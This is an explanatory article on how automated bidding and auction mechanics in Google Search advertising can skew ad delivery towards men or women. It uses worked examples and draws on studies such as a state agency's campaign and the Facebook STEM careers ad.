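# Gender skew in paid search advertising: how automated bidding produces it and how to measure it

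## What happens between a search and an ad

Paid search advertising is the sale of places on a search engine's results page. An advertiser chooses the search terms it wants its ad to appear beside, sets a budget, and on Google pays when somebody clicks the ad. Each search triggers an auction that decides which ads appear, and the advertiser can let Google's software do the bidding. Gender skew occurs when an ad reaches disproportionately many men or women compared with a stated standard. This can happen even when the advertiser has opened the ad to everyone.

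*Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) describes a US state agency that wanted to publicise a government website with tax information, advice and grants for people starting businesses. The agency hoped to reach men and women equally, in line with the state's population. Its marketing vendor bought ads on Google Search against a list of business terms, often paired with the state's name, and restricted them only by location. From April to November 2024, one campaign used automated bidding to get as many clicks as possible, and 55 per cent of the showings that Google attributed to a man or a woman went to men. In a second campaign, which had the same settings but bid for useful actions on the website instead of clicks, men received 48.6 per cent of those showings.

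A 55 per cent share means eleven showings to men for every nine to women. The gap is modest, but chance does not explain it, since the 99 per cent confidence interval runs from 54.8 to 55.4 per cent. Corpus and Koenecke could not isolate the cause because Google does not give outsiders access to its auctions. However, Google publishes an outline of how the auctions work, which shows where a gap could arise.

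### One search, step by step

Suppose a woman in that state types "how to register a small business". Google first looks for ads whose keywords, the words or phrases chosen by the advertiser, match her query. It offers exact, phrase and broad matching, and each looser type covers all the queries that the stricter types do, plus others. Even exact match covers differently worded searches with the same meaning or intent as the keyword, according to Google's *About keyword matching options*. Matching is also becoming more automated. Adegbola (2026), in *Google sets AI Max migration timeline for Search campaigns*, reported that Google would start moving older Search features into AI Max, its package of AI-driven tools for Search campaigns, from September.

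Google then discards ineligible ads, such as those aimed at another country or those it has disapproved, according to Google's *The ad auction*. If an advertiser had chosen to exclude women, its ad would also drop out here, but the agency's ad stays in.

Google gives each remaining ad a score called Ad Rank. The score depends on the bid, the strength of the competition, the context of the search, and Google's assessment of the ad and the page it links to. That assessment includes the expected click-through rate, a prediction of how often people who see the ad will click it. Google describes the context as the search terms, the person's location, the device, the time, the other results on the page, and "other user signals and attributes", which may or may not include gender.

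An ad must meet a minimum Ad Rank to appear, and Google sets this minimum separately for each auction. According to Google's *Ad Rank thresholds*, the minimum is higher for lower-quality ads and for positions near the top of the page, and it can vary with the user's location and device. Ads that meet it appear in order of Ad Rank, so a higher-quality ad can appear above one with a higher bid.

Each time the agency's ad appears on her screen counts as one impression. If she searches again tomorrow and sees the ad again, the campaign records a second impression, even though she is the same person. The agency pays nothing if she scrolls past. If she clicks, Google charges the agency for the click, often less than the bid, which is only a maximum. According to Google's *About Ad Rank*, higher-quality ads often cost less per click. If she then does what the advertiser wanted, such as signing up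 or buying something, that action is a conversion. The state agency counted a second click, on particular links inside its website, as its conversion. The next search repeats the process, and a different ad may win.

### Targeting, delivery and the campaign's numbers

The agency controlled its keywords, ad text, locations, budget and bidding goal. Targeting is the advertiser's choice of who may see the ad, and delivery is the platform's decision about which of those people actually see it.

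In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) showed on Facebook that neutral targeting does not guarantee balanced delivery. They bought ads with identical targeting and varied the content. Some ads with content stereotypically aimed at men, such as bodybuilding, reached an audience more than 80 per cent male, while some aimed stereotypically at women, such as cosmetics ads, reached one more than 90 per cent female. These results come from social media ads built to test stereotypes, so they are weak evidence of the size of any skew in search.

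An advertiser sees delivery through the campaign's statistics. The figures below are invented, for a small campaign open to everyone.

| | Labelled male | Labelled female | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impressions | 5,500 | 4,500 | 3,000 |
| Clicks | 330 | 225 | 120 |
| Conversions | 33 | 27 | 12 |
| Spend | $330 | $270 | $120 |
| Click-through rate | 6% | 5% | 4% |
| Conversion rate per click | 10% | 12% | 10% |
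| Cost per click | $1.00 | $1.20 | $1.00 |
| Cost per thousand impressions | $60 | $60 | $40 |

The "unknown" column covers people to whom Google has assigned no gender label; the labels in the other two columns are largely Google's inferences. Click-through rate (CTR) is clicks divided by impressions, so 330 clicks from 5,500 impressions gives 6 per cent for men. Conversion rate per click is conversions divided by clicks. Corpus and Koenecke instead divide conversions by impressions. In this table, women have a higher conversion rate per click than men, but both groups convert at 0.6 per cent per impression because women click less often.

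Cost per click (CPC) is spend divided by clicks. Cost per thousand impressions (CPM) is spend divided by impressions, times a thousand. Google charges by the click, but an advertiser can still calculate CPM, which equals click-through rate (CTR) times CPC times a thousand. Here a woman's click costs 20 per cent more than a man's, but a thousand impressions cost $60 for either group because women click less often.

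The male share is impressions to users labelled male divided by impressions to users labelled male or female, excluding users of unknown gender. In this campaign it is 5,500 out of 10,000, or 0.55, where 0.5 is parity. Each conversion costs $10 regardless of the user's gender label, so an advertiser who watched only cost per conversion would have no reason to suspect that delivery leaned towards men.

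### What the advertiser tells the software to pursue

Under the older method, Manual CPC, which is still available, the advertiser sets a maximum bid for each keyword or group of ads and revises it as results come in. Google also used to offer Enhanced CPC, which adjusted those manual bids automatically. It ended for Search campaigns in the week of 24 March 2025, according to Google's *About automated bidding*. With automated bidding, the advertiser chooses a goal and Google's software sets the bids to meet it.

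The simplest goal, maximise clicks, is to get as many clicks as the budget will buy. Google says in *About Maximize clicks bidding* that the advertiser can cap the bid for any one click. The software applies the same bid to all the campaign's keywords, according to Google's *Setting Smarter Search Bids*, and raises or lowers it to use the budget. The goal doesn't take into account what people do after they click.

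Maximise conversions also aims to spend the full budget, but to get as many conversions as possible. The software predicts how likely a click is to convert and sets a separate bid for each auction. Google's *About Smart Bidding* lists some of the signals behind the prediction: device, location, time of day, browser, language, the wording of the query, and whether the person is on a remarketing list, for instance because they visited the advertiser's site before. Gender is not on the list, but the list is incomplete, and several of the signals on it could differ between men and women.

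An advertiser who has an average price per conversion in mind can choose target CPA (cost per action). In the example from Google's *About Target CPA bidding*, the advertiser sets a target of $10 and the software tries to get as many conversions as the budget allows at that average, with some costing more than $10 and some less. The software gives hitting the average priority over spending the whole budget.

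Both of these goals treat every conversion as equal. Target ROAS (return on ad spend) is for advertisers whose conversions differ in value. Google's *About Target ROAS bidding* describes a shoe shop that wants $5 of sales for each $1 of advertising and so sets a target of 500 per cent. The software bids high on searches likely to bring a valuable sale and low on the rest. Another strategy, maximise conversion value, has no target and aims to get the most conversion value from the budget.

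Google uses the name Smart Bidding only for the four goals that concern conversions or their value. Maximise clicks is automated bidding but not Smart Bidding, so statements about how Smart Bidding works may not apply to it.

Until June 2026, Google's menus showed target CPA as "Maximise conversions with a Target CPA", and target ROAS had a similarly long name. Google (2026) then announced a return to the older, separate names. Google's *Changes to how Smart Bidding strategies are organized for Search campaigns* describes the change as purely visual, but the renaming affects how to read earlier research. Corpus and Koenecke call the agency's second campaign "Max Conversions" but report an average target of $2.50 per conversion, so under the current labels it would be a target CPA campaign.

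A second change that summer did alter how bids behave. Some target CPA and target ROAS campaigns with tight budgets had been beating their targets, for instance by getting conversions at $5 against a target of $10. According to Google's *Changes to target based bid strategies*, from 17 August such a campaign would drift towards its $10 target unless the advertiser lowered it. The rollout ended on 27 August, according to Schwartz (2026) in *Google's August 17 Target-Based Bidding Update Finished August 27*. Google warned of temporary shifts in traffic, so the update is a possible cause of any difference between an affected campaign's male share before and after those ten days.

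### Skew and discrimination

Delivery skew is a difference between the gender make-up of the people shown an ad and a stated baseline, so the result depends on which baseline is used. The state agency used its population, which is half male and half female, so a male share of 55 per cent counts as a skew towards men. If the baseline had been the people who typed the relevant queries, and 55 per cent of them were men, the same delivery would have shown no skew.

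Discrimination is a judgement that somebody has treated people wrongly, or unlawfully, because of their sex. That judgement depends on what the ad offers, why the gap arose and which legal test applies, so a male share alone cannot settle it. Corpus and Koenecke point out that some skew is a normal product of the system, since platforms steer ads towards the people they predict will respond. For example, few people will feel wronged if an ad for beard oil reaches mostly men.

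Skewed delivery matters more for job ads, because people who never see a vacancy are unlikely to apply for it. In the most extreme cases in Ali and colleagues' Facebook experiments, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90 per cent male and ads for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85 per cent female, again with identical targeting. US law prohibits discrimination in advertising for employment, housing and credit, and platforms do not let US advertisers in these fields target by demographic group. However, that restriction does not by itself prevent skew in how the platform delivers the ads.

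Public services fall outside those laws, but Corpus and Koenecke argue that the harm is similar when information about a public benefit reaches one group less than another. The agency's campaign is a fair example. According to the Census Bureau, women owned only 39 per cent of US businesses in 2023. The agency was trying not to widen that gap, and advertising business grants to more men than women works against that aim.

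### How search differs from a social media feed

Much of the research on skewed delivery is about Facebook, where an auction begins when an ad space opens up as somebody browses, without that person having asked for anything. Every ad whose target audience includes that person can compete for the space, so an advertiser's audience settings largely determine who is eligible to see its ad.

Search ads appear only after someone types a query, so a gender skew in who sees them can come from who is searching. If more men than women look up business grants in a given month, an ad on those keywords will tend to reach more men even if the auction treats everyone alike. The advertiser influences this by choosing the keywords, perhaps without knowing who uses them. A study of search ads therefore has to separate the gender mix of the people searching from any skew added by ranking and bidding. The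 agency's figures are not enough for this because they count only the people who saw the ads.

The ads differ too. Ali and colleagues found that changing only the picture could change who saw a Facebook ad, whereas the agency's search ads consisted of a headline and a description. Google can also have less information than a social network when it guesses a user's gender, because more people may use a search engine without logging in.

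## How bidding for clicks or conversions favours one gender

Automated bidding can show an ad to more of one gender than the other even if equal numbers of men and women search for the advertiser's keywords and rivals bid the same amounts to reach both. This can happen because the software bids for clicks or conversions, and men and women may click or convert at different rates. Which gender sees more of the ad depends on the goal the advertiser chose.

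### The bidding rule

Some advertisers want as many clicks as possible for a fixed budget. Each search offers them an impression at a price that depends on rivals' bids. Dividing that price by the predicted click-through rate gives the expected price per click. For example, if an impression costs 9 cents and has a 6 per cent chance of a click, the expected price is $1.50 per click.

The best plan is to buy the cheapest clicks first until the money runs out. An advertiser who bought one click for $2.50 and passed up another at $1.50 could have bought the cheaper one instead and saved a dollar. The advertiser should therefore buy every click that costs less than a single cut-off price, T, and none that cost more. It can do this by bidding T per click in every auction, regardless of who is searching.

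Livni Navon, Peale and colleagues (2023), in *Bidding Strategies for Proportional Representation in Advertisement Campaigns*, reach the same result with a linear programme, a standard method for getting the most out of a limited resource. Without quotas for particular groups, the best bid for a click is its value divided by a constant that reflects how much an extra dollar of budget would bring in. The click-through rate cancels out because it changes an impression's expected benefit and expected cost in the same proportion. If all clicks are worth the same, the advertiser bids the same for everyone.

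Google's description of its maximise clicks strategy is consistent with this result. Google says that a uniform bid across keywords may work as well as separate bids for an advertiser who values every click equally. It also says that the strategy does not distinguish between clicks on phones and computers when it adjusts bids.

However, a high bid per click earns Google nothing if nobody clicks, so in the textbook version the auction ranks ads by bid multiplied by predicted click-through rate, which is the most Google could expect to earn from the impression. An ad with a bid of T and a predicted rate of c scores T × c. Ad Rank has other components, and its exact formula is not public, but Google recalculates the score for every search. If the predicted rate is higher for men, the same bid scores higher when a man is searching.

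An advertiser who wants conversions cares about the price per conversion, which is the price of the impression divided by c × r, where r is the predicted conversion rate per click. The swapping argument now gives a cut-off price per conversion, K, so the right bid per click is K × r and the score is K × r × c. The advertiser now bids more per click for people whose clicks are more likely to convert.

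Research on automated bidding consistently makes the bid proportional to the predicted value of the impression. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024), a survey by Google researchers, derives a bid equal to that value times a constant that accounts for the budget and any cost target. For campaigns with a cost target, *OneBid* (2026) sets the bid to a multiplier times the target cost per action times the predicted probability that the impression leads to a conversion.

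The multiplier applies to the whole campaign, so at any given moment it is the same for men and women. Its average over a day may still differ between them, because it changes over time, though in production only about every ten minutes, according to *OneBid*. If the budget is running short by evening and women do more of their searching then, the campaign will bid less for them on average.

The proof that proportional bidding is optimal requires a truthful auction, in which an ordinary bidder does best by bidding what the impression is worth to it. According to *Non-uniform Bid-scaling and Equilibria for Different Auctions* (2023), a single multiplier can be suboptimal in first-price auctions, where winners pay their own bids, and in generalised second-price auctions, a common way of selling several ad slots at once. Proportional bidding is therefore best read as an approximation of what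 Google's software does.

### The same searchers under two goals

The following simplified example uses invented numbers. Men and women each make 10,000 searches, each search has one ad slot, and all the predictions are correct. For both genders, the price to beat is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $0.20 per impression, so an ad with a score of $0.12 wins 60 per cent of its auctions.

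| | Maximise clicks: men | Maximise clicks: women | Maximise conversions: men | Maximise conversions: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click-through rate | 6% | 5% | 6% | 5% |
| Conversion rate per click | ignored | ignored | 10% | 13% |
| Bid per click | $2.00 | $2.00 | $1.60 | $2.08 |
| Score per impression | $0.120 | $0.100 | $0.096 | $0.104 |
| Auctions won | 60% | 50% | 48% | 52% |
| Impressions | 6,000 | 5,000 | 4,800 | 5,200 |
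| Male share | 0.545 | | 0.48 | |

Under maximise clicks, the advertiser bids $2 for everyone and still reaches six men for every five women. Under maximise conversions, with the same searchers behaving the same way, it is willing to pay $16 per conversion, so it bids $1.60 for a man's click and $2.08 for a woman's. The higher bid more than makes up for women's lower click-through rate, so the ad reaches slightly more women than men.

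Under maximise conversions, the direction of the skew depends on conversions per impression, which in this example are 0.6 per cent for men and 0.65 per cent for women. If women converted 12 per cent of their clicks, both groups would be at 0.6 per cent and delivery would be even. At 11 per cent, women would still convert a larger share of their clicks than men, but men's share of delivery would be 0.52. Corpus and Koenecke's measure, conversions divided by impressions, is therefore more useful for predicting the direction than the usual conversion rate per click. In the state agency's campaigns, men had the higher click-through rate under maximise clicks, and women had marginally more conversions per impression under maximise conversions. This fits the example but does not prove that bidding caused the difference in delivery.

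A goal based on conversion value can change the gender split again. Suppose men's purchases average $50 and women's $40. An impression shown to a man then brings in an average of 30 cents in sales, and one shown to a woman brings in 26 cents. Bidding in proportion to value would take the male share back up to 0.54.

If the winner pays the price it had to beat, the maximise clicks campaign costs $610 and brings 68.5 conversions. Maximise conversions would bring about 69.1 for the same $610, but the male share would be more than six percentage points lower. The software will make this shift for roughly half an extra conversion because its goal counts only conversions, not the mix of people reached.

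The size of the skew also depends on how close the auctions are. If all the rival prices lay between $0.09 and $0.13, the maximise clicks campaign would win 75 per cent of auctions for men and 25 per cent for women, a male share of 0.75 from the same one-point difference in click-through rate. An advertiser who could afford to bid $4 per click in the original example would win every auction, and the skew would disappear. A real results page can also have several ad slots, so a lower score may move the ad down the page without removing it. The male share would not reflect that change, since an impression at the bottom counts the same as one at the top.

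Assuming that rival advertisers bid the same for men and women is also a simplification. In *Bidding Strategies with Gender Nondiscrimination Constraints for Online Ad Auctions*, Nasr and Tschantz (2019) show that higher demand for one gender can skew delivery even if the advertiser values men and women equally.

### Skew without gender as an input

The example gave men and women different click-through rates, but the software can predict such a difference without knowing anyone's gender. Suppose it predicts clicks from the device alone, with a rate of 7 per cent on computers and 4 per cent on phones. Both predictions are correct, and men and women who use the same device are equally likely to click. However, two-thirds of men's searches come from computers and two-thirds of women's come from phones.

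At $2 per click, the ad wins 70 per cent of the auctions on computers and 40 per cent of those on phones. Given each gender's mix of devices, it wins 60 per cent of men's searches and 50 per cent of women's. The male share is 0.545, the same as before.

If the software had no data on the device either, it would predict the overall average of 5.5 per cent for everybody. The ad would win 55 per cent of the auctions for each gender, and delivery would be even. The skew in this example arises because data on the device makes the prediction more accurate.

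Badanidiyuru (2026), in *Model Monotonicity in Autobidding Auctions*, analyses prediction in a similar way. The model sorts users into clusters and predicts the true average for each one. Adding a feature such as browsing history splits the clusters into smaller ones. Badanidiyuru examines when these finer predictions improve the platform's results, and finds that few kinds of auction guarantee an improvement.

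In one of its examples, two advertisers with target costs per conversion of 10 and 1 compete in four auctions. Finer predictions move one impression from the advertiser with the high target to the one with the low target, and both revenue and the total value of the conversions fall by 6.2 per cent. If the four auctions stood for four kinds of searcher, one kind would now see a different ad even though nobody's behaviour or budget had changed. Badanidiyuru warns that finer predictions can affect access to impressions and may raise fairness concerns if they rely on sensitive or very detailed features.

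Many of the signals Google lists for Smart Bidding could act as proxies for gender. How well each one works will vary by country and product, and some are probably weak.

The text of the query may reveal the most about the searcher's gender. Google gives the example of a shoe shop whose keyword "boots" matches both "leather boots" and "boot repairs". The software can bid more for the query that is more likely to lead to a sale. It could also bid differently on "women's boots" and "men's boots". For the state agency, a query about grants for mothers starting a business would be a strong hint that the searcher was a woman.

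Device, operating system and browser can work as in the example above, if men and women in the relevant market use different ones. Time of day can matter where work or childcare leaves men and women free to search at different hours. Location usually matters less, because it goes down to city level, according to Google, and most cities have similar numbers of men and women. A small town with a large military base could be an exception.

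Remarketing lists may carry much more information, because they record who has already shown an interest. According to Google's *Combining automated bid strategies with audience segments for Search ads*, all Smart Bidding strategies use signals from audience segments, such as past visitors to a website. In Google's example, an advertiser lists people who visited its site without signing up for a newsletter, and the "maximise conversions" strategy raises the bid when somebody on the list searches. If most of those visitors were men, the higher bids would be mostly for men. The list could have come from an earlier campaign that reached mostly men, and the new campaign would then inherit that skew.

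A combination of signals can indicate a searcher's gender much more reliably than any one signal. Suppose that each of five independent signals is present in 60 per cent of men's searches and 40 per cent of women's. A search with any one of them has a 60 per cent chance of coming from a man, but a search with all five has an 88 per cent chance. Real signals overlap, so the gain would be smaller. Google describes software that looks for meaningful interactions among billions of combinations of signals. Its example is a mortgage lender whose conversion rate on phones is low overall but high in the mornings, when people may research loans before work.

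Bidding software can skew delivery towards one gender without working out anyone's gender, if it finds combinations of signals that predict clicks or conversions and are more common among that gender.

### What the published list can establish

Google's list of signals omits gender, but it is only a selection. Google defines a signal as an attribute of a person or their context, which could include gender, and it already has gender labels for many users. The list therefore doesn't show whether the software uses those labels.

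The list also doesn't cover the predictions of click-through rate that go into Ad Rank. In the example, the skew under maximise clicks comes entirely from those predictions, so even a complete list of bidding signals would not show whether the system uses gender when pursuing that goal. Even if Google confirmed that no part of the system used gender, skew could still arise, as the device example shows. An advertiser therefore cannot answer a complaint about skewed delivery by pointing out that gender is not on the list.

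Google nevertheless makes advertisers responsible for making sure their use of Smart Bidding complies with the law and with its policies on personalised advertising. It advises them to learn about the signals and decide whether Smart Bidding suits their business. That is hard to do properly with a partial list of signals and no information on how much weight each one carries, but advertisers can check the results.

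### Real differences, mistaken predictions and missing data

In the worked example, women actually clicked less often than men, but a prediction error can produce the same delivery. If women also clicked 6 per cent of the time but the software predicted 5 per cent, the ad would still win 60 per cent of men's searches and 50 per cent of women's. The campaign's statistics would then show a 6 per cent click-through rate for both genders alongside a male share of 0.545, which would suggest the error.

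If men really are more likely to click, moving impressions from men to women to reach parity loses some clicks. Corpus and Koenecke, citing work by Baumann and colleagues, note that this trade-off would exist even if the predictions were perfectly accurate. If the prediction is wrong, correcting it would bring more clicks for the same money and make delivery more even.

When the software bids for conversions, a prediction error can reverse the direction of the skew. Suppose it predicted that everybody converts 10 per cent of their clicks, when women in the example convert 13 per cent. It would then bid the same for every click, as maximise clicks does, and the male share would be 0.545 instead of 0.48. An advertiser who had switched to maximise conversions hoping to reach more women would see no change in the male share.

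Some error in estimating the value of an impression is unavoidable. Han, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-Bidding under Return-on-Spend Constraints with Uncertainty Quantification*, point out that most bidding algorithms assume this value is known, but in practice a model has to estimate it from past auctions. Their method trains the model on half of the past data, uses the other half to measure how far its predictions are above or below the real values, and adjusts new predictions accordingly. In tests on public data from Alibaba and on data from an e-commerce platform, bidding on the adjusted predictions worked better than bidding on the original ones.

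This kind of correction relies on past data from every type of user, and how well it works depends on how the system defines those types. If it treated everyone on a computer as one type, predictions that were too high for men and too low for women could cancel out, making the average look right while the error for each gender remained.

When an ad appears less often to women, the campaign produces less data about them, because a lost auction doesn't show whether the person would have clicked. In *Fine-Tuning Autobidders with Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), which treats bidding as a learning problem, a lost auction yields no click and no conversion by definition. If a model counted those zeros as a lack of interest, it would underrate whichever group's auctions the campaign had won less often. A sound model has to exclude them, which leaves a smaller sample for that group.

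In the example, bidding to maximise clicks brings 360 clicks from men and 250 from women. With so few clicks, the 95 per cent range for the conversion rate is about 7 to 13 per cent for men and about 9 to 17 per cent for women. Even after 20,000 searches, the campaign's data would not reliably show that women convert better, although by assumption they do. For rare queries, the difference would take even longer to detect.

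Overestimates are also easier to correct than underestimates. If the software overestimates how often women respond, it wins many of their searches and soon has enough data to lower the estimate. But if it first predicts a click-through rate of 2 per cent for women when the true figure is 5, a $2 bid wins only 20 per cent of their searches. The campaign then gets 2,000 impressions to learn from instead of 5,000, so the error takes longer to correct.

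One remedy is to bid more than the current estimate justifies. Nasr and Tschantz cite earlier work which found that advertisers who can learn the value of a type of ad slot only by winning it should overbid to learn more. The method of Han and colleagues may have a similar effect, because it bids on the upper end of the range of plausible values, which tends to be higher where data are scarce. An advertiser on Google cannot tell how far, if at all, Google's software does anything like this.

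Google says its software learns from results for the same query across an advertiser's whole account, and Aggarwal and colleagues note that platforms can train such models on data from many advertisers over long periods. This should make it less likely that a shortage of female clicks in one campaign distorts its bids for long, but it could also bring in a skew from other campaigns. If earlier ads for business services drew most of their clicks from men, perhaps because they were selling something different, a new campaign for business grants might begin with predictions that favour men. Google also gives more weight to recent data, which helps to correct outdated predictions, but only if the ad reaches enough women to produce new evidence.

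## How competition makes one gender costlier to reach

In the examples so far, rival advertisers bid the same amounts to reach men and women. If rivals bid more for women, an advertiser who treats both genders alike will reach more men, even if men and women search equally often and are equally likely to click.

Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2019), in *Toward Controlling Discrimination in Online Ad Auctions*, describe two advertisers with similar bids and budgets. One, perhaps a women's clothing seller, targets only women. The other advertises a job and targets everybody. The clothing ad wins some of the ad slots shown to women, so the job ad reaches mostly men. If each advertiser won half of the auctions they both entered, the job ad would reach every man and half the women, a male share of 0.67. Economists call this a spillover, because one advertiser's choices change who sees another's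 ad.

The effect also appears when rivals want both genders but pay more for one. Suppose men and women each make 10,000 searches, and both click on the ad 5 per cent of the time. The advertiser bids $2 per click, which is worth $0.10 per impression. The price to beat for each impression is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $0.20 for men and from $0 to $0.24 for women.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
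| Click-through rate | 5% | 5% |
| Bid per click | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Score per impression | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Rival prices | $0 to $0.20 | $0 to $0.24 |
| Auctions won | 50% | 41.7% |
| Impressions | 5,000 | 4,167 |
| Average price paid per click | $1.00 | $1.00 |

The male share is 0.545. The advertiser would have to bid $2.40 for women's clicks to win half of those auctions too. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) mentions adjusting bids by gender as a possible remedy. Software that maximises clicks for a fixed budget would not make this adjustment, because the extra clicks from women would cost more than others it could buy.

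In the last row of the table, the advertiser pays the same average price per click for both genders, even though women are costlier to reach. It wins only when the price to beat is below $0.10, and prices below that level average $0.05 for both genders. It loses the more expensive auctions, so they don't appear in its costs.

Rivals can cause this without targeting women, because their automated bidding will offer more for women if women convert better for them. If rivals instead find men more profitable, the skew reverses and a neutral ad will reach more women.

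In search, however, advertisers compete only when they bid on the same queries. A clothes shop can compete for a woman's attention on Facebook whatever she is reading, but it has little reason to bid when she searches for business grants. Competition would make women more expensive to reach on that search only if advertisers such as lenders or accountants valued female customers more. A price gap measured on social media may therefore not apply to search.

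### The STEM careers ad

The best-known evidence for the price explanation comes from Facebook and is about a decade old. Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, worked with a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). The ad had the words "Information about STEM careers" and a picture representing those fields. The website ran a separate campaign in each of 191 countries, all aimed at both men and women over 18.

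The website initially bid up to $0.20 per click everywhere. At the end of each day it paused any campaign that had reached more than 5,000 people. If a campaign had not reached that many after a week, the website raised its bid to as much as $0.60. It did so in 29 countries, mostly wealthier ones such as the United States and Britain, where ads cost more.

Men received about 2.53 million impressions and women about 1.98 million, so 56% went to men. The gap in people reached was probably wider, because women who saw the ad tended to see it more often. In the average country and age group, the ad reached 228 fewer women than men. The average group, counting men and women separately, contained 616 people.

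Lambrecht and Tucker then looked for reasons other than price. Women were at least as interested in the ad as men, clicking on average 0.167 per cent of the time, against 0.131 per cent for men. Dividing all clicks by all impressions gives slightly higher rates, 0.177 per cent for women and 0.141 per cent for men. In a separate survey of 152 Americans, men and women gave similar estimates of how likely they would be to click.

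A shortage of women on Facebook does not seem to explain the result either. Women made up 54 per cent of US users and were more active than men. Facebook's advertising tools also listed 33 million American women with an interest in science or engineering, compared with 26 million men.

Another possibility was that the system had learned local prejudices about women's work. Lambrecht and Tucker compared countries using World Bank figures on women's employment, education and legal equality, as well as national income. None of these was statistically significantly related to the gender gap in people reached. The test is fairly rough because the equality index covered only 42 countries and the analysis grouped countries with missing data with those at or below the median. When they repeated the analysis using impressions, two of the five measures were significant. The gap was larger where more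 women worked and smaller where more girls had secondary education, which does not suggest a simple link with prejudice.

They also asked whether Facebook might be trying to get equal numbers of clicks from different groups, which would lead it to show the ad to fewer women because each was more likely to click. They found no sign of this across age groups, whose click totals differed widely, but that does not rule out balancing by gender. Men and women clicked almost the same number of times (3,570 and 3,507). This may be a coincidence, and there is no evidence that Facebook had such a policy.

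### Were women more expensive?

The remaining explanation was competition between advertisers. At the time, Facebook told advertisers how much to bid for a good chance of reaching a particular group. Lambrecht and Tucker collected these suggested bids for men and women of different ages in each country. The average was $0.45 per click, and the suggested bids for women were about five cents higher than those for men.

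If price caused the skew, the age groups with the largest premium for women should also have the largest male shares. The table below shows the campaign's impressions alongside the premium implied by Lambrecht and Tucker's regression.

| Age | Male share of impressions | Extra suggested bid for women |
|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 0.535 | $0.02 |
| 25–34 | 0.572 | $0.13 |
| 35–44 | 0.593 | $0.10 |
| 45–54 | 0.578 | $0.03 |
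| 55 and over | 0.549 | $0.08 |

The premiums match the skew well up to the age of 44 and poorly after that. The premium for women aged 45 to 54 was small, but the ad skewed strongly towards men in that group. Some of the premiums, including the largest, are also imprecise. The pattern gives the price explanation only limited support.

Rivals have a plausible reason to pay more to reach women. Lambrecht and Tucker cite an estimate that women controlled $4.3 trillion of the $5.9 trillion that US consumers spent. They also examined ads from a large online retailer of goods such as picture frames and coat racks. Women who clicked on the ads were more likely than men who clicked to add something to their cart, so a woman's click was probably worth more to the retailer.

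Rob Goldman, then Facebook's vice president of ads, listed demand from other advertisers among the reasons a campaign might reach more men or more women, according to Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men*.

### The Google test was not on Search

Lambrecht and Tucker ran similar ads in the United States on three other platforms. Their Google test used the Display Network, which places ads on other companies' websites, with a manual bid of 50 cents per click. They called it a test of Google AdWords, then the name of the system that sold both search and display ads. Later summaries, such as the one by Celis and colleagues, often list it only as Google Ads, which can make it look like evidence about search ads.

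The ad received 38,000 impressions from men and 26,817 from women, a male share of 0.59. A further 13 per cent of impressions went to people of unknown gender. Women clicked 1.71 per cent of the time and men 0.97 per cent, so women produced more clicks, about 460 compared with 370 from men.

A click from a man cost the advertiser $0.19, and a click from a woman cost $0.20. Scientific American misreported these figures as the cost of showing the ad to a man or a woman. Showing the ad a thousand times cost about $1.84 for men and $3.42 for women, mostly because women clicked more often.

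This test has a weakness that the Facebook test does not have. Google required some form of targeting, so Lambrecht and Tucker chose keywords such as "science jobs" and "engineering careers". If the websites that matched those keywords had more male visitors, the ad would have reached more men even if men and women cost the same to reach. The published results do not include the gender mix of those visitors.

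On Twitter, men received 66,243 impressions and women 52,363. On Instagram, men received 9,595 and women 1,560, but men there were more than twice as likely to click, so predicted interest could explain at least part of the gap.

Lambrecht and Tucker describe women as far more expensive to show ads to on Instagram, where a click from a woman cost $1.74 and a click from a man cost $0.95. But a thousand impressions cost less for women, at about $4.70 compared with $5.60 for men. Ads shown to women also cost less on Twitter, at $0.59 compared with $0.71. These figures do not support the price explanation, but they do not refute it either, because they leave out lost auctions.

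### Equal prices and lost auctions

Women could still have been costlier to reach in the Facebook result, even though the website paid almost the same average price for a man's click ($0.12086) as for a woman's ($0.12087). Lambrecht and Tucker point out that the website had set the same maximum bid for both genders. It may have lost many more auctions for women, and the averages don't include lost auctions because the website paid nothing for them.

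The worked example at the start of this section shows that the reply is sound, since rival prices were 20 per cent higher for women but the average price paid was the same for both genders. But average prices would also be equal if rivals treated men and women alike, so the prices paid cannot be used to determine whether rivals bid more for women.

A rough calculation suggests that rivals would have to pay about 60 per cent more per impression for women than for men to give men a share of 0.56. This assumes that rival prices started at zero for both genders, as in the example, that men and women offered equal numbers of chances to show the ad, and that Facebook predicted clicks correctly, so that women's higher click-through rate helped the ad win more of their auctions. The suggested bids were only about 12 per cent higher for women. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because suggested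 bids are per click, and a low bid can turn a small price gap into a large skew. Still, the difference is large enough that something else may also have contributed.

The click data rule out a correct prediction of less interest from women, but a mistaken prediction could still explain the skew. Ali and colleagues later found evidence that Facebook's software judged ads partly by their pictures. They made stereotypically masculine and feminine images almost transparent, so that users saw only a white square and could not respond to the images themselves. In a test open to all US adults, the ads with invisible masculine images still reached an audience about 60 per cent male, compared with about 45 per cent for the feminine ones. A picture representing science and engineering might have steered the STEM ad towards men in the same way.

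Ali and colleagues also tested the price explanation by running the same Facebook ad to the same audience with daily budgets of $1, $2, $5, $10, $20 and $50, repeating each several times. Men made up a smaller share of viewers as the budget rose, with a correlation of −0.88 when the ad was open to all US users and −0.73 with audiences built from random phone numbers. This is what one would expect if men were cheaper to reach, because a small budget buys the cheapest impressions and a larger one has to pay for more expensive ones, which include more women.

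This is stronger evidence than the suggested bids, because only the budget changed. It supports the general mechanism on Facebook, but it cannot show how much of the STEM ad's skew came from price. Lambrecht and Tucker call their evidence on rivals' bids "suggestive rather than conclusive". They had only one ad, could not see the auctions, and could not compare separate campaigns for men and women because Facebook refused to run them.

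To confirm the explanation, a researcher would need records of every auction the ad entered, including those it lost. Each record would have to show the price to beat, the ad's score and the user's gender. If the ad's scores were similar for men and women but the prices to beat were higher for women, competition would be the cause. Public auction data may not be enough. Nasr and Tschantz simulated the effect of costlier female ad slots, but their real dataset did not show which slots were for men and which for women.

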